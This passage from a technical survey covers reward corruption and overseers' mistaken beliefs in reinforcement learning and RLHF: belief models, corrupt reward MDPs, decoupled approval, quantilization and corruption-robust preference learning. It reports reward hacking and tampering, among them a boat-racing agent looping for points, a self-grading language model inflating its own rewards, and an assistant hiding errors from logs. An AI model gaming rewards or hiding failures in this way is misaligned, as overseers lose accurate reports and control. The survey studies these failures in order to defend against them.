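Knowing B gave the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF never did. But the theory explains only the two NumPy successes. The returns are ambiguous in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck.

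### If the belief model is slightly wrong

No designer will know B exactly. Theorem 5.4 covers small errors in B, provided that the ambiguity is zero. If the assumed matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ·‖G‖·Q

where ‖G‖ measures the size of the returns and Q depends only on B and Γ. The error in the learned returns therefore shrinks to zero along with the error in the belief model.

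How reassuring this is depends on Q, which grows as different trajectories become harder to tell apart. When B is square and invertible, as with the two options above, there is a simpler bound. The learner misjudges the value of any policy by at most

2·ρ·‖B‖·‖B⁻¹‖²·‖G‖

where ‖B⁻¹‖ measures how much undoing the overseer's uncertainty magnifies errors. For an overseer who recognizes the options two times in three, ‖B‖ is 1 and ‖B⁻¹‖ is 3, so with ρ = 0.01 the bound is 18% of ‖G‖. For one who recognizes them 55% of the time, ‖B⁻¹‖ is 10 and the bound is 200% of ‖G‖, which guarantees nothing useful. A learner that optimizes the wrong returns can lose up to twice the bound in regret, because it may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one.

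### How realistic this overseer is

Lang and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational overseer but acknowledge that real people aren't. They call the assumption optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad as those in their model. One of their examples supports this, because standard RLHF fails to favor the best action however the overseer chooses between observations. In the example, the best action usually leads to the better of two outcomes that look alike, but occasionally to a third that looks different. Standard RLHF gives the two look-alikes the same reward. If that reward is higher than the third outcome's, training favors an action that always leads to the worse look-alike. If it is lower, training favors the third outcome.

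The example shows that missing information can make every way of answering fail. Still, departing from Boltzmann choice does not always make things worse. In the CUDA example, an overseer who marks down all silent logs would prevent hidden errors but cause some overjustification.

The overseer's belief is a more serious difficulty. Nobody holds a probability for every possible trajectory, since even twenty yes-or-no facts about a session allow over a million combinations. Beliefs also differ between people. The model keeps each belief fixed, but a user who discovers one hidden error will probably be less trusting of the next log that shows no errors.

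Developers can avoid some of this by showing raters more. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive evaluations based on the full record with many cheap ones based on partial views. They also suggest letting raters question the system about what it did, but this requires a reliable way to find out what the system knows, which no one has yet.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. Let λₖ(s) be how strongly feature k is truly present in trajectory s, εₖ(o) how strongly the overseer believes it is present after seeing o, and wₖ how much the overseer values it. Then

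true return of s = Σ λₖ(s)·wₖ
apparent return of o = Σ εₖ(o)·wₖ

The values wₖ are the same in both lines. A learner that knows what the overseer believed can infer the values from the feedback and then apply them to what really happened.

Suppose a reviewer values a working program at 3 and a security hole at −4. Two programs both work and both have a hole. The reviewer spots the hole in the first and scores it −1, but misses the hole in the second and scores it 3. A learner that accounts for the missed hole can infer both values and correct the second score to −1. If it instead assumes the reviewer saw everything, it has to fit very different scores to two programs with the same features, and will probably underestimate how much holes matter.

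If the reviewer never noticed a security hole in any program, the feedback would contain no information about security holes, and a learned reward that favors them would fit the feedback perfectly. In general, the labels determine the true returns if the features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of feature patterns that the overseer has at some point believed to be present. This condition is much easier to meet than perfect understanding, because overseers can miss a problem often as long as they sometimes recognize it and the learner knows when they did.

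### Belief model covering

The learner still has to know the overseer's features and beliefs, and nobody has a list of either. Lang and Forré therefore propose a weaker requirement, that the learner's belief model covers the overseer's. One belief model covers another if, for every set of values wₖ in the second, some set of values in the first gives the same true returns and the same apparent returns, even if the features are completely different. If the learner's model covers the overseer's and has no ambiguity of its own, any values that fit the feedback give the correct true returns.

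A richer model covers more possible overseers but may be more ambiguous. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand that moves on a two-by-two board and should press a button. The overseer watches from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. A model that gives each layout of hand and button its own reward for pressing covers the overseer's model. But it could give +1 to one layout and −1 to its mirror image. Because the two look the same from below, the feedback would never reveal the mistake. If mirror images must have the same reward, the model still covers the overseer's and the ambiguity disappears.

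For realistic tasks, they propose taking the features from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. The model's internal activations on a trajectory form a long list of numbers, and earlier research found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of such numbers. The learner would run one version of the model on what the overseer saw, fit weights on its activations to predict the feedback, then apply the same weights to the activations of another version that processes the full trajectory.

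In the simplest case, the overseer is missing some information but understands everything they see. The same model can then serve both purposes. This is ordinary RLHF, except that during training the reward model receives only what the overseer saw. This can fail if the feedback consists of comparisons. For example, if every program looked equally valid to the overseer, their comparisons wouldn't show how much validity matters, and the learned reward could be badly wrong about programs that don't work.

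The harder case is an overseer who has all the evidence but fails to understand it. The version of the model that stands in for the overseer must then miss the same things. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They consider this the most speculative part of the proposal and haven't tested it. Models can imitate people's answers, but other researchers have found that they can sometimes detect from a model's activations that a statement is false even when the model's output is that it's true. If the stand-in's activations still represent a security hole that the reviewer missed, the learner will infer that the reviewer saw the hole and didn't mind.

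## Worst-case corruption of the reward signal

To correct for an overseer's mistaken beliefs, a learner needs a description of those beliefs, and nobody has a complete one. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues instead asked what an agent can achieve if it knows only a limit on how many of its rewards are wrong.

### The corrupt reward MDP

A corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) is an ordinary MDP with one extra part, a corruption function C. Each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. Instead it sees

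observed reward of s = C(s, r(s))

A state is corrupt if C changes its reward and honest if C leaves it alone.

One example in the paper is an agent in a boat-racing video game that learned it could score about 20% more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets than by winning, so it circled and lost every race. If the designers wanted it to win, C raises the observed reward on that loop and does not change it elsewhere on the course. A hypothetical example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always reads 1, so C(shower, r) = 1 for every r.

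C stays the same over time, so every visit to the shower produces the same false reading. Everitt and colleagues considered limiting the size of each error instead of the number of corrupt states, but decided against it because in all their examples a state with a high observed reward can have a true reward near zero.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write one-sentence summaries of news stories and grade its own work, using the grade as its reward. The reward climbed to about 0.95, while the quality of the summaries, measured against reference summaries, stayed near 0.05. With an external score as the reward, quality was about 0.20. When the model still graded itself but the grade no longer affected its reward, its grades were too high by about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Rewarding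 the model for its own grades therefore caused much of the inflation, though the model was overconfident even without that incentive.

### Every world has a mirror image

Suppose any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy (Theorem 11). They call this a no-free-lunch theorem.

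The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, where actions lead to the same places but the true reward of each state is 1 − r(s). The mirror world's corruption function first reverses the reward again and then applies C, so the agent observes

C(s, 1 − (1 − r(s))) = C(s, r(s))

This is exactly what the agent observes in the original world, so it can't tell the two worlds apart and behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total of G over t steps in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror world.

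Let M be the most that any policy can earn in the original world, and m the least. The policy that earns m there earns t − m in the mirror world, which is the most anyone can earn in it. The agent's regrets are therefore

original world: M − G
mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These two regrets add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the largest regret any policy could have in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest proves the theorem.

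Suppose the house robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 for baking cakes. In one world, the shower is really worth 0 and baking is worth 0.8. In another, the shower is worth 1 and baking only 0.2, so the baking reward is corrupt instead. Over 100 steps, a robot that showers has a regret of 80 in the first world and none in the second, and a robot that bakes has the reverse. Tossing a coin once to decide gives an expected regret of 40 in both worlds, and no policy can guarantee a lower expected regret across the two.

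As in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the learner has to assume something before its data can favor one explanation over its opposite.

### Limiting the number of corrupt states

Everitt and colleagues therefore also assumed that the designers know certain safe states are not corrupt, perhaps because they have checked the equipment in the lab, and that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. The agent knows q but not which states are corrupt.

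They also made the environment easy. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. High rewards are also common among the risky states. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of these states have a reward below δ, so at least half have a reward of 0.5 or more.

One agent maximizes observed reward, so it goes to the shower. Another treats observed reward only as evidence. It starts with a probability for every possible world, updates these by Bayes' rule, and maximizes expected *true* reward. If it concludes that the reward observed in the shower is probably false, it stays away. Theorem 16 shows that both agents can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. This is almost the worst possible regret, even though the second agent seems much safer.

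Suppose there are ten rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of these rewards are corrupt. Once the Bayesian agent has visited every room, it has nothing more to learn, because it can observe a room's reward only from inside that room. Unless its beliefs are perfectly balanced, it now prefers one room and stays there forever. If it prefers the room that reads 1.0, that room could really be worth 0.1, and the room that reads 0.1 could really be worth 1. The readings would be the same, and only two rooms would be corrupt, as assumed. The agent would then lose 0.9 per step. With 1,000 rooms it would lose 0.999 per step, even though 998 of them show their true rewards.

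The agent may have had good reason to think this worst case unlikely, and judged by its own beliefs, no other agent does better on average. But a designer who wants a guarantee can't get one just by telling the agent to pursue the true reward and treat the observed reward as evidence. The agent also needs better evidence or a more cautious way of choosing actions.

### Learning about a state from elsewhere

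In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can't check the shower's corrupt reward reading against another one, because it receives readings of the shower's reward only while it is in the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore studied decoupled feedback, where an agent in one state can receive a reading of another state's reward. They assumed that a reading is wrong only if the agent is in a corrupt state when it receives it. The robot can then go to the kitchen and ask someone there how much reward showering gives.

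Their smallest example has two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, at most one of which is corrupt.

| Feedback | Reading in room 1 | Reading in room 2 | Possible true rewards (room 1, room 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current room only | Room 1 is worth 0 | Room 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both rooms | Room 1 is worth 0, room 2 is worth 1 | Room 1 is worth 0, room 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

Suppose an agent receives feedback in two rooms, at most one of which is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, each room reports only its own reward. If the readings are (0, 1), the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). The agent can rule out only (1, 0), because then both rooms would be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, each room reports the rewards of both rooms. If both report (0, 1), the agent knows these are the true rewards, because any other answer would make both rooms corrupt.

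An agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than 2q states (Theorem 19). If q is 2, for example, readings from five states are enough, because at most two are wrong and the other three agree on the true reward. When the Bayesian agent can learn all the rewards, its average regret falls to zero over time.

The learning could be very slow. For an environment with 10 states, four actions and an average of up to five steps between states, the paper's bound on the expected learning time is about 20 billion steps. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random, so an agent that explores sensibly should learn far faster.

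Everitt and colleagues compared several sources of feedback by this standard. Careful human evaluations can qualify if people give them while the agent is back in the lab. Stories about what people value can also qualify, because they can describe any situation and an agent can hear them in many places. Watching a person act is a borderline case, since a person's choice only compares the states they could soon reach. In one example, an agent in state 2 always sees the person act as if they prefer state 2. The agent would observe the same thing if the person preferred state 1 and its sensors misread their actions in state 2. An agent that considers sensor faults unlikely will stay in state 2, and if the person actually prefers state 1, its regret is as large as possible.

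Having the evidence doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it well. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests language models in a game with two buttons, only one of which pays. After the fourth round, the payouts may swap, and the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result. If the reports reverse, either change could explain it. The models are then given a verified record of what one later round paid. This is enough to tell which change happened, because under the rules a scorekeeper who starts lying keeps lying for the rest of the game.

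Qwen2.5-72B recognized every lying scorekeeper, but it also called the honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed and the record matched the report. In cases where it had correctly identified a liar, it was asked separately which of two new buttons paid, and it accepted the liar's reports about them more than 80% of the time. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so newer models that can reason first may do much better.

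### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupled feedback into a practical training method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer how much they approve of the other, and training uses only that approval.

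Suppose the agent can either work, which the overseer rates 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, the agent receives a rating for the action it just took, so working gets 1 and pressing the button gets 10. With the decoupled method and a policy that chooses each action half the time, the button adds 5 on average to the rating of either action. Working then averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5. This keeps the true difference of 1, so training favors work.

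Uesato and colleagues prove that this cancellation works whenever tampering adds the same amount to every rating. In a simulated 3D environment, agents with standard training tampered, while those with decoupled training didn't and still performed well. The overseer was a program that gave accurate approval, including for an action's long-term consequences, which people would find much harder.

*MONA* (2025) also combines approval with short-sighted training. The agent maximizes its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. This removes the reason to learn multi-step schemes the overseer doesn't understand, but the agent can still exploit an error in the approval of a single step. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes design principles that remove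 the incentive to tamper with the reward function or its inputs.

### Choosing at random among good options

Decoupled feedback isn't always available. Everitt and colleagues' other remedy, quantilization, needs no extra data. The agent picks at random from a set of high-scoring options instead of taking the one with the highest score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had proposed quantilization in work that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes.

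In the easy environment, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. Suppose all |S| states are risky. Since high rewards are common, the list contains at least (1 − δ)·|S| states. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case these are worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ, so the expected true reward per step is at least

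δ·(1 − q/((1 − δ)·|S|))

A corrupt state could also make a good state look bad and remove it from the list. The bound at the best threshold still holds, because each corrupt state that does this is one fewer that can make a bad state look good.

A higher δ makes the honest states on the list better but the list shorter, so the agent is more likely to pick a corrupt one. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives

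average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, δ is 0.968 and the list has at least 32 states. The agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt one, and its regret is at most about 0.06. The bound rises to 0.19 if 1% of the states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10% are.

Randomness helps because, in the worst case, the corrupt state is wherever a predictable agent will go. The agent has to randomize over states rather than actions. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to the shower, an agent that picks an action at random nearly always ends up in the shower, while one that picks between the two states at random ends up there half the time.

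Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and its empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the quantilizer with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action, and with a softmax version of Q-learning, which chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

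| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning had an observed reward of about 0.92 in all three cases, nearly all of it from the corrupt tile. The quantilizer did far better with two or four goal tiles. At all three thresholds it should choose among the same tiles, the goals and the corrupt one, so we'd expect averages of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goal tiles. Most of the results are close to these, but the two higher thresholds did badly with a single goal tile, and the paper doesn't explain why.

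Results also vary widely between runs, which these averages don't show. Even with four goal tiles, an agent that chooses uniformly at random stays on the corrupt tile forever in one run out of five. That risk may be acceptable if the agent would otherwise end up there in nearly every run, but not if a single bad outcome would be a disaster.

Few real tasks let an agent collect high rewards by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues therefore extended the method to policies that collect reward from many states. The extended version has a much weaker bound, and they describe it as too demanding to implement.

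### Quantilization with a trusted starting point

Taylor's original version starts from a distribution of actions that the designers trust, such as what people would do, instead of counting states. It samples from the top share of that distribution by score. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% chooses any given action at most 100 times as often as the action occurs in the trusted distribution, so its expected harm is at most 100 times as high. If people would take a disastrous action one time in a million, the quantilizer takes it at most one time in 10,000.

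Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that this guarantee holds even if the score can overrate an action by any amount, as long as it can underrate it only by a limited amount. Otherwise, actions outside the top 1% could have huge hidden benefits that offset huge hidden harms inside it. The trusted distribution would then look fine on average, while the quantilizer would choose only from the harmful part.

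Carey also trained quantilizers on human play in three simulated tasks. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a standard agent learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the standard agents in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping task, and only when they used the top 1%. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

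*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the practical objection that designers have to find a distribution they can trust and decide how selective to be. Greater selectivity seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

Best-of-N sampling, a common way to get better answers from a language model, has the same weakness. The system generates N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as before. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that as N grows, the score keeps rising, but the true reward rises at first and then collapses. Its method for finding the best N requires some true reward scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers the reward model is uncertain about, because the model is most likely to err on unusual answers.

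### Corruption that stands out from its surroundings

An agent may also be able to spot corrupt states if it knows that true rewards change gradually between states. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the distance between states is known and that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than that distance. They call corruption "spiky" if the observed rewards violate this limit more at every corrupt state than at any uncorrupted one.

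In one of their grids, the true reward falls gradually from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges, but two corners with a true reward of 6 have an observed reward of 11. The square next to one of these corners has a reward of 7, so the observed rewards differ by 4 over a single step. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they break the rule and marks them as corrupt, worst first, until the remaining states are consistent. It then gives each corrupt state the lowest reward that the remaining states allow. For this corner, that is 7 − 1 = 6, which happens to be the true reward.

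A standard agent went to a false corner and earned a true reward of 48. With the detection algorithm it earned 64, the same as an agent that could see the true rewards, though it needed 1.8 times as much data. In a second grid, the best route passed through corrupt squares, which broke one of the assumptions of the optimality proof. The agent still earned 64, with 2.1 times as much data. Outside a toy grid, it is hard to find the right distance. False rewards pass as normal if the distance is too generous, and the algorithm may discard real ones if it is too strict.

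More recent theory limits the share of corrupt readings instead of the number of corrupt states. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), the agent has a fixed probability at each step of seeing a reward chosen by an adversary instead of the genuine one. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also lets the adversary falsify the agent's information about which state it is in, a possibility that Everitt and colleagues had left open. Learning is easier in these models than in a CRMDP, where every reading from a corrupt state can be false. If at most 10% of the readings are false in every state, the agent can estimate a typical reward well by visiting the state repeatedly and taking a robust average, such as the median.

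### How well this describes human overseers

The majority vote in Theorem 19 works because a reading's accuracy is assumed to depend only on where the agent is when it receives the reading. This assumption suits a faulty sensor, but a human bias usually depends on what the person is judging. A rater who prefers long answers will overrate a long answer wherever the agent asks about it. All the readings then agree, and the agent becomes certain of the wrong reward. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions.

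More judges help only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. With independent errors, a majority vote of the models should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case on average. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. People disagree about many of the items, but the estimate was also about two on a test where the models chose the better of two answers.

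A safe state avoids the problem if it gives access to a judge without the bias. For the assistant that hides its installation errors, that judge could be an evaluator who reads the full record instead of the log. There may be no such judge for a preference that nearly everyone shares.

The other remedies also have trouble with a preference for length. Decoupled approval cancels an error that affects all ratings equally, but this preference affects only the ratings of long answers. Spike detection flags sudden jumps, but a bias that grows steadily with length looks as smooth as a real preference.

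Quantilization doesn't depend on the cause of an error, so Everitt and colleagues suggest it for human mistakes as well. But its regret bound depends on the fraction of states that are corrupt, not on the size of the errors. Suppose a rater adds 0.05 to the reward of every long answer, and half of all answers are long. Half the states are then corrupt, and the bound allows a regret of 0.91. Yet an agent that maximizes the observed reward can't lose more than 0.05, because the answer it picks can be overrated by at most that much. For a mild, widespread bias, the limit on error size that Everitt and colleagues rejected is the better assumption.

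Everitt and colleagues' model fits people best when errors are rare and large, as when a usually reliable reviewer misses a serious security hole. It also assumes that the corruption function never changes. But an assistant that flatters its user may change how that user rates everything afterwards, and they list corruption that the agent can influence as an open problem.

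## Learning when some preference labels are corrupted

A corrupt reward MDP limits how many states show a false reward. Developers who train on people's comparisons need a similar limit on how many of the labels are false.

### Two limits on corruption

When the dataset is complete before training starts, researchers usually assume that at most a fraction ε of it is corrupted. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) let the attacker change both the labels and the record of what the rater compared.

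If the system keeps collecting comparisons as it learns, the usual limit on corruption is C false labels over K rounds. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026), the adversary sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and can also react to what the system has learned so far.

Both limits count false labels whatever their cause, so the guarantees apply broadly but are sometimes more cautious than necessary. A learner can correct for random flips if it knows they affect 10% of labels, but if it knows only that up to 10% are false, it has to allow for all of them misleading it in the same direction.

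### Careless, malicious and strategic raters

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, aim to protect against both careless and malicious raters. Their example of a careless rater is an untrained person who prefers a household robot that finishes quickly, overlooking the risk to the furniture. Their malicious rater wants a content filter to fail. They cover both cases by assuming a limit on the number of false labels.

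Strategic raters want the trained system to suit them, and report whatever best achieves that. They may not want to do harm, and would tell the truth if lying gained them nothing. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters and two possible answers. The first answer is worth 0.5 to each rater. The second is worth 0.75 to one rater and nothing to the other. A system that maximizes the average should choose the first answer, but the rater who prefers the second can get it chosen by misreporting. That rater gains 0.25, and the average falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

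Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one existing method, a single strategic rater can leave the group with almost none of the reward it could have had, even with unlimited data. Assuming that only a small fraction ε of labels is corrupted gives little protection if the group is small, since one rater in a group of ten supplies 10% of the labels and may misreport all of them.

### What resistance to strategy costs

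A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategyproof method with k raters achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, which is 5% for 20 raters.

The proof models training as an election in which the raters vote. A theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that if voters can't gain by lying, the voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between two particular options. The first kind of rule does badly when all the other raters want the opposite, and the second does badly when both options are nearly worthless.

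Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. Suppose three raters assign one feature the weights −1, 1 and 2. If the first rater reports −5 instead, the average changes from 0.67 to −0.67, which reverses the system's behavior, but the median is still 1.

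Because the weights are only estimates, a rater can still gain a little by misreporting. This gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per rater. The loss in average reward is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

where d is the number of features. The first term is the price of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as raters join. That requires the two to converge in large groups, as they do if the weights are spread symmetrically. If most raters care nothing about a feature and a minority care a great deal, the median ignores the minority however large the group is. The second term grows with the number of raters, so doubling the group means collecting four times as many labels from each person to keep the term constant.

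The assumption that features are independent is also strong. It fails if more detailed answers are always longer, because then no policy can raise detail without raising length. A strategyproof method ensures only that a saboteur does no better by lying than by openly voting for a bad outcome, so the saboteur can still do harm.

### Limiting the influence of each label

Methods that assume a limited number of false labels usually begin by reducing the influence of suspicious ones. Mandal and colleagues fit a reward to the labels, set aside the share ε of labels that this reward makes least likely, and fit again to the rest, repeating until the fit stops improving.

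Dropping surprising labels can make the learner overestimate how strong a preference is, because it infers that strength from how often a noisy overseer makes mistakes. Suppose 90 of 100 labels favor one answer. If the learner drops the other ten, the preference looks unanimous and the estimated gap in reward has no upper limit. Mandal and colleagues prevent this by limiting the size of the reward weights.

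Bukharin and colleagues keep every label but let the learner excuse some of them. They add a correction δ to each comparison:

P(chosen answer wins) = σ(Δ + δ)

Here Δ is the learned reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Each correction adds λ·|δ| to the training loss, so the learner makes one only where it improves the fit enough. For a given Δ, the best correction is

δ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − Δ)

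This limits the influence of any one label. In ordinary training, a label raises Δ with a gradient of size 1 − σ(Δ), which is 0.5 if the model is undecided (Δ = 0) and 0.95 if the model favors the other answer by 3 (Δ = −3). With λ = 0.2, the gradient has size 0.2 in both cases, so a label that contradicts the model has no more influence than one on a pair where the model is undecided.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the learned reward gaps is at most of the order of (s + m)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, m the number of rewards to learn and n the number of labels. This bound shrinks to zero only if s grows more slowly than n. However, the proof sets the penalty at the equivalent of λ = 1, where a correction always adds more to the penalty than it takes off the training loss. Every δ is therefore zero, and the method is the same as ordinary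 reward-model training. The theorem thus gives no reason to expect that the corrections help, and the evidence for them is experimental.

Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on computer-generated labels with three kinds of error: Boltzmann noise, short-sightedness and rare but extreme mistakes. They scored each robot by its return as a share of the return from training on the true reward. The corrections improved the average score in almost every test. With moderate Boltzmann noise, for example, they raised a four-legged robot's score from 0.67 to 0.85 and a hopping robot's from 0.41 to 0.65. But when a quarter of the labels were extreme mistakes, the scores were only 0.16 to 0.26 with the corrections, compared with 0.08 to 0.21 without them.

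They also applied the method to Llama-2 7B, a small language model, using two public human-labeled datasets. Claude 3 Sonnet judged each trained model's outputs against those of the starting model. Ordinary DPO had a win rate of 59.9% in dialogue and 57.7% in summarization, and the corrections raised these to 64.1% and 62.1%. With 800 test prompts per task, chance could account for some of these gains.

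The learner corrected 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarization labels. Claude 3 also disagreed with these labels more often than with the rest. However, the percentages aren't measured error rates, because they depend on λ and because the model can wrongly assign a low probability to a correct label.

### From a set of possible rewards to a cautious policy

Even after limiting the influence of suspicious labels, the learner can't tell exactly which labels are false. If 90 of 100 labels favor an answer and up to ten may be false, the honest count could be anywhere from 80 to 100, and the reward gap could be as small as 1.4 or far larger. Mandal and colleagues therefore keep every reward whose average log-likelihood is close enough to that of the best fit. The allowed difference has one part that shrinks with more data and another, proportional to ε, that doesn't.

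The learner then chooses the policy whose worst result across this set of rewards is best. Suppose two rewards remain possible. Compared with the starting model, policy A gains 8 under the first reward and loses 4 under the second, while policy B gains 3 under the first and 2 under the second. The learner chooses policy B because its worst result is a gain of 2. The learner can always keep the starting model, for a gain of zero, so if the set contains the true reward and the learner computes the worst case correctly, the chosen policy can't be worse than the starting model.

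The reward lost to this caution depends on what the data cover. Mandal and colleagues prove three bounds on this loss, measured against a good target policy. The table shows how each bound depends on ε and leaves out all other factors, such as task length and the number of features.

| What the data must cover | Dependence on ε | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction in which behavior can vary | ε·exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
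| What the target policy does | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| What the target policy does, by a further measure as well | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Mandal and colleagues describe the first bound as almost proportional to ε, which is true when ε is very small. At 1%, though, the extra factor is about 8.6, so the bound is only slightly better than √ε. The second row has a fourth root partly because the algorithm has to estimate slopes from noisy values. For the third row, they built an algorithm that calculates the slopes directly.

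*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* extends this approach to several agents, each with its own preferences. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent would gain by changing only its own policy. With n agents, the total they could gain by switching grows almost in proportion to n·ε under full coverage, and as n·√ε under a weaker condition. The weaker condition requires data on an equilibrium and on every way a single agent could depart from it, because the learner can't rule out a profitable switch without knowing what it would earn. Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, so the paper gives a faster algorithm for a looser kind of equilibrium, with the same dependence on ε.

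These results assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, but a language model's reward depends on its input in far more complicated ways. Mandal and colleagues tested their methods only in small simulations and left language models to later work.

### Why the guarantees need coverage

Even if only a small share of all labels are false, they can make up most of the labels on a rare kind of answer. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons of computer programs, and only 800 compare a program with a security hole to one without. If 1% of all labels may be false, those 1,000 false labels could include all 800. False labels on 600 of the 800 would be enough to teach the learner to favor programs with security holes, although 99.4% of all labels would be correct.

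Assuming honest raters never err, their labels are certain to be the majority in this dataset only for kinds of answer with more than 2,000 comparisons. A model that can learn about one kind from another needs fewer, but its comparisons must vary enough in every feature direction that affects the reward. The first bound of Mandal and colleagues requires the variation in the least-covered direction, suitably scaled, to be at least 5ε. Tolerating more corruption therefore requires more data on the rarest features.

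An average error bound can be small despite this problem. Bukharin and colleagues average the error over the comparisons in the dataset, so the 800 comparisons of security holes hardly affect it. But a policy trained on the learned reward may write insecure programs far more often than they occur in the data.

Choosing the policy with the best worst case weakens the requirement on the data. If the data contain little about some kind of answer, the set of possible rewards includes some that rate it very badly, so a cautious policy avoids it. The data then only have to cover what a good policy would do, but the learner also gives up good behavior that was rare in the data. Kleine Buening and colleagues, however, need each rater's labels to cover all policies for their limit on strategic gains, because a misreport might lead the system to almost any policy.

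### Learning while the labels arrive

A system that keeps collecting comparisons can fill gaps in its data by trying things out, so it does the opposite of the cautious learner and chooses the policy with the highest best-case result across the rewards that are still possible. If the policy turns out badly, the system incurs regret, but the new labels rule out the reward that made the policy look good.

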